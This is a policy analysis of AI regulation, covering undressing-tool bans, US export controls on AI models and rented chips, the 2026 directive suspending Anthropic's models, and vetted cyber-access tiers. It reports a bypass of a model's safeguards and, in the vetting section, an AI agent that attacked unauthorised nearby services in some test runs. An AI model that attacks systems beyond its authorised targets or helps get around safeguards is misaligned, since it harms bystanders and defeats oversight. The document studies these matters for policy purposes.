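The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish or threaten to publish intimate images without the person's consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice. But the Act does not target the tools used to make them, as CBS News pointed out. Making an image and keeping it private does not break this law, and neither does selling the software used to make it.

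Local authorities have used older laws against the sellers. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing websites under California's unfair competition law. The sites had attracted more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of them were offline or unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. The city has since moved to force Apple and Google to remove dozens of undressing apps, according to International Business Times Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*.

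In January 2024 England and Wales made it an offence to share fake intimate images, and two years later made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to. In December 2025 the British government announced that it would ban the supply of undressing tools. Until such a ban takes effect, regulators have to act against these tools on other grounds. In November 2025 Ofcom, which regulates online safety, fined the operator of one undressing site £50,000 for not checking whether its visitors were adults.

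### How free speech law limits American bans

The EU's regulation acknowledges that its ban restricts freedom of expression, and justifies this by limiting the ban to realistic images of identifiable people. American legislators have less freedom to pass such bans, because the First Amendment forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images of children, which applied even to images that showed no real child and were not legally obscene. Laws that protect an identifiable victim have fared better in court, and in 2020 Minnesota's supreme court upheld one against publishing private sexual images. In 2025 Minnesota legislators considered going further and restricting the tools themselves, with fines on companies of up to $500,000 for each use of an undressing tool. Some legal scholars doubted that the bill would survive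 a challenge.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this doctrine to two policies for dangerous AI: making certain research secret, and requiring developers to get government approval before training a model, publishing its weights or selling hosted access.

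A secrecy rule would be a classic prior restraint, in which the government forbids someone to publish particular information. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To keep one in place, the government has to prove that publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. The wording goes back to a judge's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A paper describing a somewhat better way to train models would rarely pose such an immediate threat.

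Mark and Scher expect an approval rule to fare better for two reasons. First, they doubt that the First Amendment protects weights. In Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, an appeals court did not extend the protection of source code to object code, the version of a program written for a computer to run. Weights are also instructions that nobody reads. Second, even if a court decided that weights were speech, it would probably treat the approval rule as an administrative restraint, which is lawful if the procedure is fair. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, take any refusal to court and carry the burden of proof there.

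The comparison seems sound, although the authors favour restricting dangerous models and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether weights are speech. The practical difficulty is that testers may need weeks to find out what a model can do, whereas a censor can watch a film in an afternoon. Mark and Scher also warn that Congress would have to pass a new law first, because courts no longer let agencies claim such large powers under old ones. Even then, they warn, agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

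Secrecy rules have one precedent in their favour, the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar material.

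### Cutting sellers off from customers and money

One objection to banning undressing tools is that a ban will burden law-abiding companies without stopping the rest. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the EU amendment banning them, told Tech Policy Press in *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that compliance would cost most AI providers little because they already prevented such images. If so, the ban will change little at those companies. Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, found that on the day the ban took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites, whose sellers the ban was meant to stop.

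Supporters of the ban reply that even sellers beyond the reach of European courts need customers to find and pay them. For both, these sellers usually depend on large companies with offices and assets in Europe. The Commission therefore began with those companies. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they kept undressing apps off their services. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* notes that such a request can lead to an investigation and a fine, but is not itself a finding that a company has broken the law.

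App stores have removed many of these tools, usually after outsiders found them. Arora reports that Apple removed 28 apps after the January search and later restored two whose developers had changed them. Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies* reports 25 removals by Apple and 31 by Google. Three months later, the same search terms still brought up undressing apps, and the stores were showing advertisements for some of them. Apple then removed another 15 apps, and Google removed seven.

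Advertising followed a similar pattern. In June 2025 CBS News found hundreds of advertisements for undressing tools on Meta's platforms. Meta deleted them and announced new detection technology. *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown* (americansunlight, 2025) reported that September that more than 4,000 others had run since. EU law requires platforms to disclose who pays for an advertisement, but Meta had let advertisers give names such as "AB" or "111". It showed accurate business names for the same apps in Singapore and Taiwan.

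Some sellers now disguise their products. In November 2026 AI Forensics, a European research group, described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet-photo editors. The apps opened a hidden undressing tool only under certain conditions, apparently including that the user had arrived through an ad on Meta's platforms. A reviewer at Apple would have seen only the harmless version. Customers paid through Apple's and Google's own systems. Apple removed 19 of the apps, Google had already taken down most of those in its store, and Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts. The network had at one stage been registering about 30 new websites a week, so it could probably replace some of what it lost.

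Companies that host websites or process payments may have more power than the stores, because a site cannot easily do without them. Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of the 85 sites it examined. In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for fake pornography of real people, closed permanently after a company it relied on withdrew service. That August, 47 American attorneys general sent letters asking search engines and payment companies to do more against such pornography. A seller who loses card payments can switch to cryptocurrency, but some casual customers will not use it.

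Sellers who disguise their apps also probably reach far fewer people, because they cannot say what the apps do. AI Forensics found 27 of the network's apps on Google Play in September, with about 350,000 downloads in total, an average of 13,000 each. The 64 apps that anyone could find by searching in January averaged about 11 million. The comparison is unfair, since the hidden apps were newer and many of the others also had ordinary uses. Still, reaching fewer people should matter in this trade because many customers are likely to be acting on impulse, although a determined one can still run an open-weight image model at home.

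So far the evidence is mostly about removals, which are a poor guide to how many people still use the tools. The new ban allows a better test because it applies in the EU but not in the United States. If visits to undressing sites fall in France and Poland after December 2026 but stay steady in the United States, the ban has probably had some effect, although customers who disguise their location would make the result less clear.

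## Export controls on models, chips and rented computing

Export controls restrict what companies sell abroad but not what they sell at home, the reverse of the EU's ban on undressing tools. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since 2022. In June 2026 it applied an export control to the use of an AI model for the first time, and in November it extended its chip rules to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

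### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs most American controls on dual-use products. An exporter must determine how the rules classify the product, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If that combination requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. BIS can refuse the sale or approve it, with or without conditions such as a limit on quantity. Anyone who deliberately exports without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison.

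American export rules still apply after a product leaves the country. The owner may need a licence to ship it to a third country, or to change its user or purpose within the same country (an "in-country transfer"). The rules also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including the chips that Taiwanese plants make for the American designer Nvidia.

Technical knowledge can leave a country without a shipment, because an engineer who learns to build something in California can go home and build it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that if a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, American law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A company that employs an Indian engineer on a temporary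 visa may need the same licence to show her a design as it would to send the design to India.

BIS normally publishes a new control as a rule that applies to everyone. To act faster, it can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and without public comment. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, and six weeks later published a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that these letters are private and usually concern particular customers, and that BIS has sent them fairly regularly to chip companies.

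### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining the most advanced AI models before their release. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days in advance. According to Compliance Week, Trump also asked for a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme should cover. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

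A week later Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, describes Fable as a version of Mythos with extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public. Within days another company told the government that its researchers had found a way around some of those safeguards. Press reports identified the company as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power.

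On the evening of 12 June Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow flaw in its safeguards.

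On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, writing that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve the organisations named in an annex, those organisations' foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Fable stayed offline, although Mythos was more dangerous. That choice makes sense if officials trusted a short list of American infrastructure operators more than they trusted the safeguards on the public version.

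Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In a letter reported by DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, Anthropic added a filter for harmful hacking requests and warned that for some weeks the filter would mistakenly divert some ordinary programming work to an older model. Anthropic also promised to share information about misuse and to let the government examine models before release. Trump's order had left such examinations voluntary four weeks earlier.

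### The legal grounds

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when a product is too likely to reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

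The military intelligence rule is an awkward basis for such a broad order. Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign spies. But the rule concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian accountant using Fable for a spreadsheet. The firm knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

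Both grounds also assume that the export rules cover models. The rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other product, and Lutnick's letter did not identify that product. Rozenshtein suggests that the government might point to software for conducting cyberattacks, which is already controlled, so a working exploit that a model writes for a foreign customer could count as controlled technology. That would justify stopping Anthropic from supplying exploits to foreigners. It would justify stopping all foreign use only if the company's filters could not separate exploits from everything else, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

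The hardest legal problem is that customers who use a hosted model never receive a copy of the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if the foreigners received no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

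Legion, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June after losing access to Fable, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored foreign access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. BIS can therefore claim the same power over another developer, and nobody knows whether a judge would agree.

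### The dispute over the evidence

According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side by saying that a trusted company had shown that the bypass turned Fable into something like a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, in July, he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said that the government had made its own assessment of the risks. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, because an is-informed letter does not need the approvals that a licence does.

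Anthropic gave a different account, saying that the demonstration it had seen uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The US government, AISI and several private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and none had found a general method for removing them. The company admitted that somebody probably would one day, since no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to ban a model, no developer could release any.

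Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", CyberScoop reported. Critics quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders.

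The case for the order depends on whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. If it unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, which no other public product matched, a pause of a few weeks while Anthropic improved its filters was a reasonable precaution. If Stamos is right, an attacker who lost Fable could have switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the order achieved almost nothing. The public evidence favours Stamos, who had at least seen an analysis of the research. Government testers may have found something worse, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders cannot compare the two accounts.

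Even if the danger was real, nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous customers. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept his account while a French hospital's security team lost theirs. The order would have made more sense as a limit on the weights, which a foreign spy could copy and keep.

Some critics doubted that security was the real motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of AI, and the company was fighting the label in court. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and its willingness to relax other export controls. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. None of this proves that the motive was political, but because the government had sent a private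 letter to one company and published no criteria, it could not easily show otherwise.

### Who may be an approved customer

OpenAI received no such letter, but it also limited its next model. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and offered it at first only to about 20 customers approved by the administration, whom it did not name. The company told reporters that such a process should not become "the long-term default", and expected a wider release within weeks. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported an objection from Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, without any law or oversight.

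Developers had been choosing customers for their most dangerous models since April, but now officials had a veto. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other leading developers have accepted a similar arrangement. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The scheme is legally voluntary, but a company that refuses an early review risks a letter like Anthropic's.

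A place on the list is valuable because a bank or software company that gets a new model early can find flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same help, and may also gain on its competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and describes confusion about the programme outside the administration. Secrecy is partly justified, since a published list would show hackers which companies have strong tools worth stealing. But the government could publish the criteria without the names. Defenders left off the list could then find out why and apply again, and officials would find it harder to reward political friends.

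### Chips that companies rent

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country, such as Malaysia. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments (BIS 2026).

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022 and which many developers have used for training,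 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. For the newer B200, which scores about 36,000, it is about 333 chips.

This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of leading developers. Chips typically run well below their top speed during training. At 40 per cent of top speed, 758 H100s would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold at which an earlier American rule classed a model as among the most advanced. The limit is low enough to affect other uses too, such as adapting an existing model or running one for many customers.

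Splitting a large order between several sites does not necessarily avoid the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that are linked to share work. Unlinked sites appear to count separately. If so, a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of twenty such sites and stay within the limit at every one. It would struggle to train a single large model across them because the chips could not exchange data quickly, but it could use them to answer customers' requests, since each group of chips can work alone.

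The exporter must also obtain records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS will presume the exporter knows of a forbidden use if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. The rule also covers a customer from outside the listed countries who is training a model for a Chinese company. These checks should expose an ordinary subsidiary but are less likely to expose a shell company whose owner lies. The data centre also performs the checks itself, although it earns money from every customer it accepts.

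BIS has avoided the legal problem it faced in June by regulating the chip instead of the remote use. A data centre in Malaysia needs American chips, and sending them there is plainly an export. If the centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies, the change of use can count as an in-country transfer, so the owner needs a licence even for chips it already has. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The same reasoning does not obviously cover a data centre in Texas, whose chips never leave the United States.

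The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Users headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on each sale, according to National Law Review (2026). A separate requirement now applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between organisations approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight.

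BIS also argues in the new rule that some earlier rentals were illegal, because an existing control already required a licence when a company from a listed country used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invites companies that had read the control differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's reading contestable. If courts accept it, BIS could punish deals that many companies had believed were lawful, and cloud providers may become more cautious about Chinese customers whatever the limit is.

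### Smuggled chips

Chips also reach China illegally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would amount to about 185 times the new rental limit. Such estimates rely heavily on press reports and on traders who may exaggerate what they can supply, so the true figure could be far from 140,000. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia has disputed claims that smuggling is widespread.

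Criminal cases provide firmer figures, but only for smugglers who are caught. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Members of the scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At about $30,000 a chip, the case involved some 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the central estimate for 2024. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, but not Super Micro itself, with helping to divert servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors claim that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025. If the allegations are true, this scheme was several times larger than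 the Texas case, and the lower estimates of smuggling begin to look improbable.

Smuggled chips are a better target for enforcement than copied models. A smuggler who loses a shipment has to pay for another one, and a large cluster of chips needs a building, a lot of electricity and regular repairs. But the chips come in small boxes worth tens of thousands of dollars each, which are easy to move, and the buyer can use them for years without contacting the seller again. The November rule closes off legal rentals, which may make smuggling more profitable, because some Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia will now pay more to have them at home.

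BIS has had limited means to respond. It asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global. As of July 2026, it had added no one to its trade blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The November rule gives the agency many more companies to watch.

### Sales that the government approves

The government can also weaken a control by granting licences, as it has done for chips bound for China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow exports of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of sales. Under a BIS rule issued in January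 2026, officials judge applications for chips of about that level case by case, instead of refusing almost all of them. An American laboratory must test the chips before export, and Nvidia may send China at most half as much as it sells in the United States.

The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, with more memory. A single licence for 10,000 of them would allow about thirteen times the November rental limit into China. The only apparent reason to treat renting 800 such chips in Malaysia as more dangerous than owning 10,000 in Shanghai is that officials have examined the Shanghai buyer and can attach conditions to the sale. Fewer chips may have been sold than the licences allowed, because the Chinese government has at times discouraged its companies from buying American chips.

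In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who ran American export controls in the 1990s, sets out a respectable case for selling chips to China, along with the case against. Supporters argue that chip companies need the revenue to pay for their next designs, and that Chinese customers who can buy American products have less reason to develop their own. Opponents argue that the sales help China catch up, and that some of the chips will reach people nobody approved. Reinsch thinks both camps underestimate the harm their own policy would do. The government's share of the revenue makes the decision harder to trust, because it gives officials a financial reason to approve sales they are supposed to judge on security grounds.

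The November rule itself has smaller exceptions. Chinese companies can still rent any number of chips for systems that only recommend products or videos, if somebody files a report with BIS. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and other large Chinese companies run such systems on a huge scale. The same chips could also train a language model, and an outsider cannot easily tell how they are being used.

### The end of the control on model weights

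In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list. The restriction covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. It was part of a larger rule that sorted countries into three tiers, with eighteen close allies at the top. Companies and several allied governments disliked the tiers, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026.

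Few restrictions in this area had a better legal basis than the control on model weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the most natural fit for export law, because they are the technology itself and a file that crosses a border is clearly an export. Weights are also what a government should most want to keep at home, since a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. But under the deemed export rule, enforcing the control might have required a developer to get licences for the foreign researchers who work on its models, some of whom also build its safeguards.

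The practical loss is probably small for now, because leading American developers have strong commercial reasons not to send their best weights abroad. If one decided to sell a copy to a foreign government or install one in a foreign data centre, BIS could send another is-informed letter. But BIS would first have to learn of the plan, whereas a standing rule would require the developer to ask for permission.

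### The cost to allied defenders

The June order made no exception for allies. Read literally, it covered even the AISI staff in Britain who had helped test Fable's safeguards. When the government began restoring access, it approved American organisations first. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that foreign businesses and public bodies lost access without notice and usually had no claim under their contracts, because the developer was obeying the law. Plans for a supplier's failure had rarely covered the possibility that the supplier's government might forbid it to help.

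The immediate damage was probably modest. Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, Anthropic's older models kept working, and competitors sold similar products. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which a defender can fix without the newest model. A ban would do more damage if it came during a serious attack, or after hospitals and power companies had come to rely on one model to find and repair flaws.

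The greater damage may be to allies' trust. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares this with satellite navigation. The United States long kept the power to degrade or deny its GPS signal, so the Europeans spent billions on their own system, even though the United States was a close ally. Few countries could afford to do the same for AI, so many would turn to open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar prediction. If an American ban pushed allied defenders towards Chinese models, it would undermine the purpose of export controls.

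A good deal of this is speculation. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, claims that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere, but an eighteen-day interruption would hardly show up yet in long-term contracts. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a clumsy one, but that either way it was not a deliberate attempt to cut off Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too, but a hospital in Lyon that depends on the model has much the same problem whatever the motive was.

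Chip controls do similar harm, but more slowly. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States and Singapore a close partner, yet a cloud company from either country now needs a licence for chips that Amazon could install in the same city after filing some paperwork. Israeli chip designers without prior approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight. This harm is easier to justify than that of the June order, because smugglers have used companies in South-East Asia, the rules are public, and affected companies can comment on them until 19 January 2027.

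The United States could spare allied defenders most of this and still be able to act quickly. It could agree in advance on a list of allied agencies and infrastructure operators that would keep their access during an emergency, as Lutnick's second letter let approved American companies keep their foreign staff. The list could not be very long, because every added name increases the risk that somebody will misuse or leak the access. But Lutnick needed two weeks to produce the American list after the models became unavailable, and a defender under attack may not be able to wait that long.

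## Developers that sell only to vetted customers

OpenAI began vetting some customers in February 2026, four months before the government restricted Anthropic's models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trial scheme for security professionals alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on a task alone for hours or days. In April the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests, and in May it made the scheme part of a larger programme called Daybreak.

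Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its limited release of Mythos Preview, on 7 April with a much smaller group. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among the first members and reports that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams its less capable models with looser restrictions.

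### What each check can establish

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form asks applicants for identification and a professional reason for using the models. OpenAI acknowledges in it that these measures will not prevent all misuse. Members also make legal attestations about their work. A false story is easy to write, so the form is weak evidence of good intentions, but the company can compare it with the customer's later behaviour.

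The identity check establishes a customer's name. Justicz, the hobbyist who found the Ubuntu flaw, needed only a photo of his driving licence. A criminal can use a borrowed or stolen document, or his own if the police have never caught him. The check can also reject an honest researcher who works under a pseudonym or whose documents the system does not recognise. It may be most useful after a customer has been admitted, because it makes it harder for someone the company has expelled to return and gives the police an initial lead.

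Evidence of purpose is more informative. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepts security teams protecting systems they own or maintain, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Such a record takes time to build, and the software makers who received the reports can confirm it, but a talented beginner does not have one. Permission to test a particular network is even harder to establish, since the developer would have to ask the network's owner.

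The company then assigns the applicant to a tier. Since August OpenAI has had two, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for offensive testing, such as simulated break-ins. Anthropic has had three since October. Defense Access requires an identity check and a paid subscription, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. Red Team Access requires proof of a genuine business and can take a few weeks. Specialized Access is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government. Sorting people by employer also leads to mistakes. A skilled tester who works alone can apply for OpenAI's Red tier but not for Anthropic's, and a careless employee of a large security firm may get more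 access than he needs.

The tier determines which safeguards remain. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), filters screen ordinary customers' requests, and the model is trained to refuse some of them. The Blue tier removes the filters, and the Red tier also replaces the model with one trained to refuse less. Each company tested how much this affects responses to requests for help with attacks.

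| Access | OpenAI: advanced requests completed | Anthropic: simulated attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 1.5% | 0 of 50 |
| Defensive tier | 2.0% | 4 of 50 |
| Offensive testing tier | 95.0% | 34 of 50 |

OpenAI measured whether GPT-5.6 models would answer, and Anthropic measured whether Opus 5.5 could complete the task, so the two columns are not comparable. But both show that most of the help with attacks is available only at the offensive tier, where the checks are stricter. The columns probably understate how useful the defensive tiers are to an attacker. Justicz had only Blue access, and finding a flaw is a large part of exploiting it. He told Fernholz that OpenAI seemed to have since made Blue worse at finding flaws.

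Vetting checks the person who applies for an account, but someone else may use it. The Verge Today reported in May that at least a few unauthorised parties had gained access to Mythos, despite Glasswing's small membership. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since September. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that API requests to the company's newest cyber model must by default come from approved networks. These measures make an account harder to steal, but they don't stop a member from reselling what he gets from it.

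Logs are the only evidence of what customers do once they have access, and they do not show whether a test was authorised. If a developer closes an account on suspicion of misuse, the customer keeps any exploit they already have. A mistaken closure cuts off a defender who may be responding to an emergency.

An honest customer's AI agent can also attack the wrong system. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and tested it by giving it a difficult assignment with easily breached services nearby. Riley reports that the model attacked one of those services in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. This training protects bystanders from mistakes but does much less to stop a customer who lies about which systems he may test.

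### Why rare attackers are hard to screen out

Even an accurate check refuses many more honest people than attackers if attackers are rare. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 20 of them malicious, a check that stops 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the rest would turn away 18 attackers and 499 honest people.

20 × 10% = 2 malicious applicants admitted

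9,980 × 5% = 499 legitimate applicants refused

The check lowers the share of malicious people from one in 500 applicants to about one in 4,700 members, but it refuses about 28 honest applicants for each attacker it stops.

Suppose a stricter check stops 95 per cent of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 15 per cent of legitimate ones. It would keep out one more attacker and 998 more defenders. That could be worthwhile for a model that can shut down a power grid, but hardly for one that finds common programming errors. This is the best argument for tiers, since a single standard would be too strict for most defenders or too lax for the most dangerous work.

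The 90 per cent figure also assumes that each attacker applies once. If all 20 can try five times under different names, with a 10 per cent chance each time, about eight will eventually be approved. Identity checks help by making repeat attempts recognisable. A refused attacker can still try another developer, unless developers tell one another whom they have refused.

Monitoring has the same difficulty. If it flags half of the malicious members each month and 1 per cent of the honest ones, staff will receive about 95 false alarms for every real one. They may start to dismiss the alarms or close accounts without looking closely.

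### A small group or a large one

Anthropic wanted to start with a small group so that its members could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In April, it claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". If the makers of widely used software get access first, everyone who installs their updates benefits. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said that a general release would need stronger safeguards than any developer had yet built.

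OpenAI argued that nobody should decide centrally who may defend themselves. It wanted its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) holds that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. OpenAI wanted defenders to qualify by passing a check, whereas Anthropic initially chose them for the importance of their software.

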